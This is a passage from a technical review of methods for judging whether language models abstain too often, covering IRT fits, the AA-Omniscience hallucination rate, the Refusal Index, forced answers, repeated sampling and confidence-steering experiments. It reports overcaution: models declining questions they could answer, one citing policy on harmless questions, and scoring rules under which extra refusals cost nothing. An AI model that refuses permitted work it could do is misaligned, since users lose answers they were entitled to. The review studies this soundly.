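Better answer keys don't solve the shortage of reference models, but an analyst can sometimes get more information from each model by using the probabilities it assigns to the answers. On a multiple-choice question, one model might give the right option a probability of 0.45 and the next best 0.40, while another gives the right option 0.40 and the same wrong option 0.45. A response matrix records a 1 for the first model and a 0 for the second, although their probabilities are almost the same.

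Takayama and Shimizu fit a 2PL that accepts either kind of data. If q is the probability a model gives to the right option, its cell contributes

q ln P + (1 − q) ln(1 − P)

to the quantity that the fit maximises. When q is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary log-likelihood for a right or wrong answer.

In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong answers gave slightly smaller standard errors for the items than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. By that measure, each model with probabilities helped slightly more than two models without them. But Takayama and Shimizu chose how much the simulated probabilities varied without basing it on real systems, so the actual gain could be larger or smaller.

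Adding data could also make the estimates worse. When Takayama and Shimizu started with probabilities from 100 models and added right-or-wrong answers, the errors in the item parameters rose at first. The fit gives every observation the same weight, however noisy. For example, averaging 100 measurements that each have a variance of 0.1 gives an average with a variance of 0.0010, but adding 50 with a variance of 1 raises it to 0.0027. Takayama and Shimizu suggest weighting the observations by their precision in future work, which should avoid this problem.

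Probabilities can also give a finite difficulty to a question that no reference model gets right. If four models with abilities of −1, 0, 1 and 2 give the right option probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35, the Rasch version of this fit estimates a difficulty of 2.43 without any prior. However, the formula has no lower asymptote to account for guessing. If each model gives all four options a probability of 0.25, the estimated difficulty is only 1.89. A fifth model with an ability of 2 then gets a P of 0.53, so at a threshold of 0.5, declining to answer looks like over-abstention, even though the reference models were only guessing.

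The MMLU analysis shows another problem with interpreting P. It combined probabilities from 6,487 entries on one leaderboard with right-or-wrong answers from 79 entries on another, including 22 models that appeared on both. For those 22, the right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher ability estimates. Much of the gap seems to arise because a model that always picks its most probable option can answer correctly without being sure. If it gives the right option a probability of 0.45 and no other option more than 0.40, it will always answer correctly. Yet if the fractional fit gives a P of 0.45, an analyst using a threshold of 0.5 would approve of the model abstaining.

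More data can't fix the difficulty estimate for a question whose results are unrelated to the estimated ability. Even with over 6,500 entries, Takayama and Shimizu estimated a discrimination of zero for 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions. They calculate the difficulty, b, by dividing by a slope proportional to the discrimination, so b is very unstable when the slope is small and undefined when it is zero. For those 121 questions, the fit gives no boundary to compare an abstention with.

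The method also doesn't cover many of the questions and models an analyst would most like to judge. It needs fixed answer options, which open factual questions don't have. It needs the model's answer probabilities, which some developers don't release, and a model that reasons before it answers has no single next-word probability to record. Many frontier models would therefore still contribute only right-or-wrong answers, which give the least information about difficulty on the hardest questions.

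## Forced answers and repeated sampling: checking abstentions directly

When a language model abstains from a question, an analyst can often ask it again instead of using IRT to infer how it would have answered. Methods that do this compete with IRT and are also the obvious standard to test it against. However, the most widely reported statistic about abstention does not account for what the model would have answered.

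### The hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs independent tests of AI models, publishes AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. The definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

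According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rates in November 2026 were 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. On a leaderboard from shortly before their release, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

The benchmark also has a net score, which runs from −100 to 100 and penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero. Gemini 4 Carbon now has 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46, although the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the published figures imply roughly the following:

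| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one earns, a model should answer only when its chance of being correct is above 0.5. Gemini declined 37% of the questions. That was the best choice if it would have answered only a fifth of them correctly, but it should have attempted them if it would have got four fifths correct. Its hallucination rate is 11% in either case.

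Over-abstention improves the hallucination rate. In the earlier example of 100 equally hard questions, a model got 50 right, got 10 wrong and declined 40, for a rate of 10/50, or 20%. Suppose its developer makes it more cautious, and it now declines another 40 questions, 31 of which it used to get right. With 19 right answers, 1 wrong one and 80 abstentions, its rate falls to 1/81, or about 1%. Its net score also falls, from 40 to 18, but a model that knew only those 19 answers, got 1 question wrong and declined 80 it couldn't answer would also score 18.

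This can affect a model's overall ranking. In the fifth version of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination 5%. If the index simply adds the two weighted percentages, Claude Fable 5.1 gets 6.80 + 1.56 = 8.36 points from them. If, out of every hundred questions, it declined one more that it would have answered correctly, it would get 6.70 + 1.67 = 8.37 points, so declining a question it could answer would not lower its score.

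### Asking again without the option to decline

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, look at the answers behind the abstentions. They ask a language model every question with permission to decline, then ask the declined questions again with instructions that it must answer. (They call an abstention a refusal, but they exclude refusals on safety grounds.) In the 100-question example, the two passes give this table:

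| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered in the first pass | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Declined, then forced to answer | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Pan and colleagues use such a table to calculate a Refusal Index, defined as Spearman's rank correlation between the model's chance of declining a question and its chance of answering it wrongly. An index of 1 means that the model is always more likely to decline a question that it is more likely to get wrong. An index of 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

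One run shows only whether the model declined and whether it was wrong, not these chances. Pan and colleagues therefore use a Gaussian copula, which links two quantities through a pair of correlated normal variables. Each question gets two hidden scores, one for how strongly it tends to produce abstention and one for how strongly it tends to produce error. Each score has its own cut-off. The model declines if the first score is above its cut-off and gives a wrong answer if the second is above its own. The totals in the table determine both cut-offs. An abstention rate of 40% puts the first at 0.25, since 40% of a standard normal distribution lies above that value, and an error rate of 35% puts the second at 0.39.

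That leaves the correlation ρ between the hidden scores. If they were unrelated, the model would have declined 40% of the 35 questions it gets wrong, or 14. It declined 25 of them, and the copula reproduces that number when ρ is 0.68. A standard formula converts this to a rank correlation:

Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2) = 0.67

By the standards of real models, 0.67 is high. Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on five datasets, and these are some of the results on SimpleQA:

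| Model | Right | Declined | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 36% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 50% | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 41% | 0.12 |

Accuracy explained only about 24% of the variation in the index, and model size was not strongly related to the index either. The developer mattered more. Both Claude models and most of the Qwen models had a higher index than expected from their accuracy, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models had a lower one.

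We can use the copula in reverse to estimate how many of Claude Sonnet 4's abstentions were mistakes. The model's figures imply that, if forced to answer every question, it would have got about a quarter right overall and about a fifth right among those it declined. At a threshold of 0.5, declining those questions was therefore better than answering them, even though it declined far more than any other model in the table.

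The other four datasets test recall of Wikipedia and the use of a supplied passage. Five models had an average index of 0.48 on the Wikipedia questions, but 0.32 when the passage lacked the answer and 0.24 when it contradicted itself. The questions in those last two sets have no right answers, so forced answers to them can't be checked. Pan and colleagues therefore mixed each set with an equal number of Wikipedia questions. As a result, the lower figures partly reflect whether models decline unanswerable questions more often than answerable ones.

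### What the Refusal Index leaves out

The Refusal Index is meant to stay the same when a model becomes more or less willing to answer. Pan and colleagues tested this by giving five models four prompts, which ranged from mild advice to answer only when confident to strong encouragement to decline. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged 0.39 for the share of questions declined and 0.31 for the share answered correctly, but only 0.09 for the index. The index's coefficient was 0.03 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.23 for Gemma-3-12B. One published index value for Gemma-3-12B, 0.25, lies outside its own 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

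This stability is also the best evidence for the copula. A single table can't test it, because with both totals fixed only one number can vary, and some value of ρ will reproduce that number exactly. Checking whether one value of ρ fits the same model at several refusal rates does test it, because no single value may fit them all.

The ranking of models is less stable. Pan and colleagues compared rankings across eight settings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings agree. The Refusal Index scored 0.47, while plain accuracy scored 0.87. The index scored highest only after they statistically removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate from every measure, with 0.49 against 0.30 to 0.39 for the others. This supports the claim that the index measures something separate from accuracy, but it may rank models differently on different benchmarks.

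A measure that ignores how often a model declines can't detect over-abstention. The more cautious version of the model in the example answered 20 questions, 19 of them correctly. If forced to answer the 80 it declined, it would get 46 right. Its Refusal Index is 0.65, almost the same as before. At a threshold of 0.5, the original model was right to decline its 40 questions, but the cautious version should have answered its 80, because it would have got 57.5% of them right. An analyst needs only the bottom row of the two-by-two table and a threshold to determine this, not the copula.

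The two-pass estimate can also be well below the true index when a model's behaviour varies between attempts. Suppose that, on half the questions, a model has a 0.7 chance of declining and a 0.7 chance of being wrong if forced to answer, and on the other half both chances are 0.3. Both chances rank the questions in the same order, so the index is 1 by definition. But if the replies in the two passes are independent for each question, only 29% of the questions will be both declined and wrong, compared with 25% if declining and error were unrelated, and the two-pass estimate will be 0.24. Pan and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, so their figures may understate how closely models' abstentions follow their chance of error.

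They compared the Refusal Index with a more direct measure. For each SimpleQA question, they drew 100 replies, counted how often the model declined, and calculated how well that frequency separated right answers from wrong ones. Across models, this measure correlated with the index at 0.85, so the understatement probably affects the size of the index more than the comparison between models.

### Asking the same question many times

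Repeated sampling estimates a model's own chance of answering a question correctly. It can therefore help determine whether a P of 0.27 describes many unsure models or a few that know the answer, which can't be determined from one answer per cell.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) uses the method to prepare training data. The researchers asked a small open model, Llama 3.2-3B, each question five times, with three new example questions in the prompt each time. Another language model compared the replies with the reference answer, and the share it marked correct became the question's knowledge score. The table gives the share of general (HaluEval), medical (MedQA) and science (SciQ) questions with each result.

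| Right answers out of five | HaluEval | MedQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 67% | 14% |
| 1 | 13% | 16% | 9% |
| 2 | 9% | 8% | 9% |
| 3 | 9% | 5% | 11% |
| 4 | 9% | 3% | 16% |
| 5 | 12% | 2% | 41% |

Between 31% and 45% of the questions are in the rows between the top and bottom, which would be empty if the model always succeeded on facts it knew and always failed on the rest. The results on HaluEval and SciQ also clearly don't cluster around one value, as they would if all the questions had the same chance of success. Both readings of P therefore seem partly right for this model. Changing the examples between attempts may have caused some of the variation, so the middle rows could include facts that the model recalls reliably with one prompt and not with another.

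The scores also depend on how the researchers grade answers. When they required an exact match with the reference answer, the share of HaluEval questions for which no answer was marked correct rose from 48% to 67%. In a check on 500 replies, the language model's grades matched a human annotator's on more than 93%, while exact matching did so on only 63% to 71%. An analyst who used exact matching would judge many abstentions justified on questions the tested model could answer.

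Five attempts are too few to judge one abstention. Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of answering a question correctly and should answer whenever that chance is above 0.5. It will get two or fewer right out of five about 32% of the time, and the analyst will wrongly call the abstention justified. The chance of this error falls to about 15% with 25 attempts and about 2% with 100.

The researchers needed less precision because they wanted a training signal, not a final judgment. They fine-tuned the model on the same questions, giving more weight to those it already knew, and added an "I don't know" marker after the answer when the knowledge score was zero. The trained model still gives an answer when it adds the marker, so an analyst can check that answer without prompting the model again. However, an answer followed by "I don't know" isn't quite the same as an abstention.

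On HaluEval, the trained model put the marker on 11% of its right answers, compared with 50% for R-Tuning, an earlier method that divides training questions into known and unknown. Of the marked answers, 92% were wrong with the new method and 80% with R-Tuning. These percentages are best judged against the share of all answers that were wrong. On MedQA, 83% of R-Tuning's marked answers were wrong, but so were 80% of all its answers, so the marker gave almost no information. With the new method, 91% of marked answers were wrong, compared with about 82% of all answers.

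### Cost and meaning compared with IRT

Suppose a model declines 300 of 1,000 questions. Forcing an answer to each takes 300 more calls, and sampling 100 answers to each takes 30,000. Building a response matrix from 100 reference models takes 100,000 calls, but the analyst can reuse it for every later model. Public leaderboards also already supply many of the answers.

Forced answers measure the rate of over-abstention much more precisely than IRT does. In an earlier calculation with 300 abstentions, the best IRT estimate was that the model knew 40 ± 39 of the answers. If the model got 40 of the 300 right when forced to answer, the margin would be about ±12, even if those 300 questions were a sample from a much larger set.

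The methods also estimate different things. If a model gives the Finnish organist's birth year correctly in 20 attempts out of 20, that is strong evidence that it can recall the year, but IRT might still give it a P of 0.27 because few other models can. An abstention would then look justified under IRT even though repeated sampling shows it to be a mistake.

IRT is still useful when asking again is impossible or uninformative, for example when the developer has withdrawn the model or the model keeps declining whatever the prompt. IRT's estimate also doesn't depend on how the model behaves when pressed for an answer.

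An analyst can also combine the two approaches. Takayama and Shimizu's version of the 2PL accepts fractions as well as zeros and ones, so each cell could hold the share of repeated samples that were right. That would remove some of the noise in the reference models' answers, but the analyst would still need many different reference models.

### Labelling questions in advance

Another approach is to decide before testing which questions a model should decline. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark of 1,200 questions. A model should answer the 960 taken from public datasets and abstain on the other 240, which were constructed so that no answer has support. Some of these 240 ask about invented people, institutions or works, others combine plausible elements into a relation for which there is no evidence, and the rest leave out information needed to choose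 one answer.

They tested nine open models on 1,080 of the questions. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Answerable questions: right | Answerable questions: declined | Unanswerable questions: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 6% | 92% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 44% | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34% | 36% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 0.1% | 11% |

Meng and colleagues call an abstention unnecessary if the question is answerable, so Qwen3-8B has 312 unnecessary abstentions out of 867 answerable questions. The term is misleading for finding over-abstention, because a question's "answerable" label is the same for every model, while the right decision depends on what each model knows. Qwen3-8B got only 54% right on the answerable questions it chose to answer. It would probably have got fewer than half of the other 312 right, in which case declining them was the better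 policy at a threshold of 0.5.

IRT could help divide those 312 questions into ones the model would probably have got right and ones it wouldn't. Neither IRT nor forced answers nor repeated sampling can do this for the 240 constructed questions, because every answer to them counts as wrong.

High abstention on such questions may not even show that a model recognises the limit of its knowledge. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones using only the frequency of words and strings of letters. Given a random pair with one of each, it scored the unanswerable question higher 98% of the time. Words such as "composer", "observatory" and "festival" were among the signs of an unanswerable question. A language model could use similar cues and decline because of the question's style. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the classifier's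 success as a warning about the benchmark.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on questions that have no definite answer. It gathers 20 datasets and sorts the cases where a model should abstain into six kinds: the answer is unknown, the premise is false, the answer may be out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. Some datasets pair answerable questions with unanswerable ones. For one, the researchers copied school mathematics problems, keeping the final question but removing the information before it. IRT can estimate the difficulty of the original problem from the models' answers, but not the difficulty of the copy.

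The out-of-date questions are a partial exception, because they have a right answer that a model trained recently enough may know. But these questions are then easier for newer models than for older ones of equal ability. This violates invariance, so a single difficulty value for each question would be wrong for both groups.

Kirichenko and colleagues mainly report recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained. Among models from 2025 and earlier, recall ranged from near zero on a set of medical cases with missing details to almost 100% on a set of questions with unknown answers. Average recall was almost the same for the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, and often invented the missing context. If these results hold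 for newer models, a higher θ on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a model will decline a question that has no answer.

### When the yardsticks go wrong

Forcing an answer can change more than the decision to abstain. Under the standard prompt in *Know2Guess*, Llama-3-8B declined almost none of the answerable questions and got 41% of them right. With a prompt that asked only for the best short answer, it got 35% right, judging by its published score. With so few abstentions to remove, the new prompt must have changed the answers, or at least how the grader read them. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same change raised accuracy from 8% to 29%, mainly because the standard prompt had led it to cite policy on two thirds of the questions, nearly all of them harmless.

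Pan and colleagues checked for this effect by comparing answers under different prompts, and more than 90% kept the same mark. But they could only compare questions that the model answered under both prompts, so the check offers limited reassurance about questions that a model declines whenever it can. If a model still declined in the second pass, they counted the reply as wrong, which understates the knowledge of a model that keeps declining.

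Lucky guesses cause an error in the other direction. If a blind guess succeeds one time in ten, the model in the 100-question example probably knew about 12 of the 15 answers it got right when forced. If each question had four options, it probably knew only about 7. Repeated sampling largely solves this if the analyst shuffles the options between samples, because five blind guesses among four options will all be right only about once in a thousand times.

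The first pass also depends on its prompt. When Meng and colleagues replaced their standard prompt with a more compact one, Llama-3-8B declined 73% of the unanswerable questions instead of 11%, and its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 41% to 37%. An analyst who reports that a model abstains too often should therefore also report the prompt, since a small change in wording might reverse that conclusion.

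### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have used IRT to grade a language model's abstentions, or compared IRT's results with those from forced answers or repeated sampling. Such a study would be fairly simple. Researchers could force every reference model to answer every question, so that the response matrix contains no abstentions. They could estimate the examined model's ability from its forced answers to a separate set of questions, then add up P over the questions it declined and compare the total with the number it got right when forced.

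Much of the data for this check may already exist, since the forced answers that Pan and colleagues collected could form a response matrix with 16 models and several thousand SimpleQA questions. With only 16 models, the standard error of each question's difficulty would be at least 0.55, which is too large to judge most questions individually. But the matrix might still show whether IRT systematically overestimates what models know about the questions they decline.

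## Experiments on what abstention follows: own knowledge or shared difficulty

IRT gives a question the same P whether the language model answered it or declined. If the model declines questions that are hard for models in general, P already accounts for that difficulty. If it instead declines questions because it recognises its own gaps, P overstates what it knows about them, as in the earlier 100-question example. The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on which of these happens.

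### Whether models know what they in particular can answer

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested how well 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could predict their own success on six benchmarks. They turned SQuAD, a reading test, into a test of recall by removing the Wikipedia passages, and they removed the answer options from MMLU-Pro. Before each model tried a question, they asked it whether it could answer correctly without further help, then compared its yes-or-no replies with its actual results.

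An ordinary correlation between two models' yes-or-no replies is misleading if one says yes more often. Suppose model A says yes to 80% of questions and model B to 30%, and A says yes to every question that B does. The models could rank the questions identically and differ only in how confident they must be to say yes, yet their ordinary correlation is just 0.33. The tetrachoric correlation, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1900, corrects for this and is 1 for A and B. Like the copula behind the Refusal Index, it assumes hidden, normally distributed scores with cut-offs. Here the scores are the models' levels of confidence, and each model says yes above its own cut-off. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between these hidden scores that reproduces how often both models say yes.

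Moran and Whiting ran a factor analysis on these correlations. They also scored each question on the main confidence factor and on the main factor in the models' results, then correlated the two scores. They call a question contested if between 10% and 90% of models answered it correctly and between 10% and 90% indicated that they could.

| Benchmark | Variance in confidence, first factor | Second factor | Confidence and results, all questions | Contested questions |
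|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 55% | 29% | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 17% | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| LegalBench | 36% | 31% | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| SciCode | 37% | 18% | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| OmniMath | 36% | 21% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MathBench | 25% | 12% | 0.21 | 0.00 |

Moran and Whiting conclude that, on factual tasks, models share one sense of which questions are hard and differ mainly in their cut-offs. The cut-offs seem fairly stable, since models' shares of yes replies typically correlated at about 0.5 between benchmarks. But "one sense" slightly overstates the agreement, because LegalBench has two factors of nearly equal size, and the second factor on SQuAD is more than half as large as the first. They attribute some of this to models that say yes to nearly everything or nearly nothing, whose correlations are hard to estimate.

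The correlation between confidence and results on SQuAD falls from 0.59 to 0.23 on contested questions, and Moran and Whiting suggest that confidence there follows surface cues such as length and vocabulary. But some fall is inevitable, because removing the extreme questions reduces the spread of both scores. If both scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.59, keeping only the questions within one standard deviation of the average on both would lower it to 0.24. We can't calculate the effect for SQuAD, because the paper reports 1,015 contested questions in a sample of 1,000. The models' shared confidence is still a poor guide to the questions on which they differ, but the low correlation isn't good evidence that confidence follows something other than difficulty.

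A more direct test of self-knowledge compares two models on the same question. Suppose Claude predicts that it can name the Finnish organist's birth year and Gemini predicts that it can't. If each model's confidence reflects its own ability, Claude should do better than Gemini on questions like this. For every pair of models, Moran and Whiting calculated Kendall's τ between the difference in confidence and the difference in success. The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on OmniMath and 0.072 on MathBench, where 0 means no relationship.

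Even these small values could arise without self-knowledge, because a stronger model tends to be more confident and more often right. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MathBench, where it came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason. Many of the reasoning models solved the problem while considering whether they could, and based their reply on the result. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it. The distinction hardly matters for abstention, since a model that tries a question, fails and then declines has made a good decision.

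They also tested how well several signals separate the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. The first is the model's own confidence, measured as the share of yes replies in 20 attempts. The second is pooled confidence, the average of one reply from each model. The third comes from a simple classifier that uses features of the question and of the model's explanation for its yes or no, such as length and the number of hedging words.

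| Benchmark and model | AUC, own confidence | AUC, pooled confidence | AUC, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| MathBench, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| OmniMath, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1-70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

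Pooled confidence predicted better in six of the seven cases and about equally well in the seventh. So to predict whether Claude 3 Haiku will know a fact, asking 20 models whether they know it works better than asking Haiku 20 times. This fits the idea that confidence is mostly a shared sense of difficulty, but doesn't prove it. An average over many models has less random error than one model's judgement, so it could predict better even if every model had some private knowledge of itself. A stricter test would check whether adding the model's own confidence to the pooled confidence improves the prediction.

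The classifier's results suggest that the explanations contain information missing from the final yes or no. But that information might also be about shared difficulty, because a model may hedge more on questions that are hard for every model.

All of this evidence concerns models' self-reports. None of the models had the option to decline, and a model that rates itself able to answer a question may still abstain when it has to commit to an answer.

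### What happens when models may decline

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and first made four models choose an answer to each. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option, rescaled on other questions to match the model's accuracy. They then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt recommended caution and warned, falsely, that some questions might have no right answer.

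The models answered every question in the first round, so we can estimate how they would have done on the ones they declined in the second. The estimate assumes that, on the questions a model answered in both rounds, it got about the same number right each time.

| Model | Right when forced to answer all | Declined | Right among answered | Estimated right among declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 60% |
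| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 66% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 59% |

The models were less likely to be right on the questions they declined than on those they answered, but the difference was small. The odds of answering were 1.4 to 1.8 times as high for a question the model would get right as for one it would get wrong. This ratio was 8.3 in the earlier 100-question example, and about 1.6 for students on the multiple-choice questions in PISA. An analyst who dropped GPT-4o's abstentions would estimate a 69% chance of success on the questions it declined, which is about nine points too high but a much smaller error than in the 100-question example. The format might partly explain the small difference, since lucky guesses are common with four options and one of the incorrect options was unrelated to the question.

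At an answer threshold of 0.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen should have answered the questions they declined, taken as a group. But the prompt didn't state a penalty for wrong answers, so the models had no threshold to follow.

### Confidence as a predictor of abstention

To find out what the decision to abstain depended on, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic model:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)))

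Their difficulty score is a success rate, so a higher value means an easier question. For GPT-4o, confidence predicted abstention much better than difficulty did. A 0.1 increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and difficulty added almost nothing once confidence was accounted for (p = 0.053). When the fit also included features of the question's wording and how easily a search could find relevant text, the standardised effect of confidence was about ten times larger than that of any other predictor. The other three models had similar coefficients for confidence, and difficulty remained a significant predictor only for Gemma.

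Confidence still left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. For GPT-4o, the pseudo-R², a measure of fit from 0 to 1, was 0.11 with confidence alone and 0.02 with difficulty alone.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that models go by their own knowledge and not by how hard a question is. Kumaran and colleagues measured difficulty for all four models by the share of 20 runs, with the options in different orders, in which GPT-4o got the question right, which is not an IRT estimate. For GPT-4o itself, the score therefore estimates its own chance of success, which a good decision to abstain should depend on. GPT-4o's abstentions hardly followed the score, which is a sign of weak self-knowledge.

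For the other models, the score is a poor measure of shared difficulty because it uses only one reference model. Gemma's own success rate over 20 runs had a correlation of only 0.44 with it. A noisy measure of difficulty will predict abstention less well than a better one, even if abstention depends on nothing but difficulty. Suppose that abstention depended only on shared difficulty, that a model's confidence had a correlation of 0.8 with it, and that GPT-4o's success rate had a correlation of 0.4. If the errors in the two measures were unrelated, a linear regression with both as standardised predictors would give confidence almost five times the weight of the success rate, even though the model's confidence reflected no self-knowledge.

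Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to rate in words how likely its answer was to be right. These ratings predicted correctness poorly, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for probability-based confidence on the same questions. (The main text reports higher AUCs for probability-based confidence than the supplement does, such as 0.90 instead of 0.75 for GPT-4o.) But the ratings helped predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for the probabilities, so models abstain partly for reasons that have little to do with whether they would be right.

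The results from inside Gemma were similar. A classifier trained on Gemma's internal activity just before it answered predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUC of only 0.59. This signal didn't help predict abstention beyond what the two measures of confidence already predicted. The internal activity did contain other information about whether Gemma would abstain, but what that information represents is still unknown.

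### Changing confidence directly

Kumaran and colleagues then changed Gemma's internal activity to test whether low confidence causes abstention. They recorded the activity on 50 correctly answered questions, 25 where Gemma was confident and 25 where it wasn't, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the activity on 500 other questions should raise Gemma's confidence, and subtracting it should lower it. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest change towards low confidence, 7.0% with the strongest change towards high confidence, and about 28% with no change.

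This is strong evidence that the internal activity Kumaran and colleagues changed affects abstention. That activity may not be purely confidence, however. They chose the 50 questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded that of the abstention option, so the change they added may include a tendency to abstain that is separate from confidence.

Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% as the share it answered rose from about a third to nearly all. The published figures imply that it got about half of the additional questions right. Its knowledge presumably stayed much the same, so an IRT analyst who estimated θ from forced answers would use the same P in every condition. At a threshold of 0.5, the analyst would correctly find far more over-abstentions after the push towards low confidence.

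### Do the two studies conflict?

The results are compatible because the studies used confidence to predict different things. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's confidence predicts whether it will abstain. Moran and Whiting found that a difference in confidence between two models hardly predicts which one will succeed. Both would be true if models used their confidence to decide whether to abstain, and that confidence mostly reflected how hard a question is for models in general.

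This is a plausible reading, but neither study tested it. Kumaran and colleagues did not check whether their four models were confident about the same questions, and the two studies measured different kinds of confidence. A model's yes or no before trying a question might reflect only general difficulty, while the probability of its chosen answer might also reflect whether it remembers the fact. In Kumaran and colleagues' data, the ratings in words and the probabilities correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43.

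The Refusal Index doesn't help decide between the explanations, because it would be positive for a model that declined whatever most models get wrong.

The most direct evidence comes from Moon, who fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, to answer a question only if its own estimated chance of being right was above the stated threshold. Moon compared its choices with those of other policies that answered the same number of questions. The model chose better than a policy based on surface features, such as question type and the subject's popularity. But it did no better than a policy of answering the questions that other models tended to get right, or than a copy trained on another model's estimates. Moon concludes that OLMo 3 had learned how hard questions are in general rather than what it knows itself.

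The same experiment on Qwen2.5-7B had a different result. Training the model on its own estimates gave a small but statistically clear advantage over training it on another model's. The evidence is weak, because it comes from a single training run tested on 500 questions, but it suggests that small models can learn something about the gaps in their own knowledge. Both experiments tested models trained to abstain, and models without that training may behave differently.

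The missing test would be easy to run with data in which the model had to answer every question, including those it had declined. Researchers could group questions by IRT difficulty and check whether, within each group, the model does worse on the questions it declined than on those it chose to answer. If it does equally well on both, shared difficulty explains its choices. In Kumaran and colleagues' data, the accuracy gap between answered and declined questions was only about 7 to 12 points before any such grouping. If shared difficulty accounts for some of that gap, self-knowledge can explain only the rest.

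### Knowing the odds without applying the threshold

A model can also estimate its chances well but use the wrong threshold for abstaining. In the last part of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated level, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Abstention rose with the stated level, but the models abstained too readily. A model with 80% confidence should abstain half the time when the stated level is 80%. GPT-4o did so at 46%, Gemma at 54%, Qwen at 67% and DeepSeek at 76%. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated level was just 10%, although a blind guess among four options would be right 25% of the time.

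Moon's main experiment tested whether smaller open models follow a stated scoring rule. It used the rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues and covered 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

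Models declined at one threshold and then answered at a stricter one on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on up to 40% for one version of OLMo 3. A model that followed the rule would never do this if the threshold didn't change its estimate of its chance of being right.

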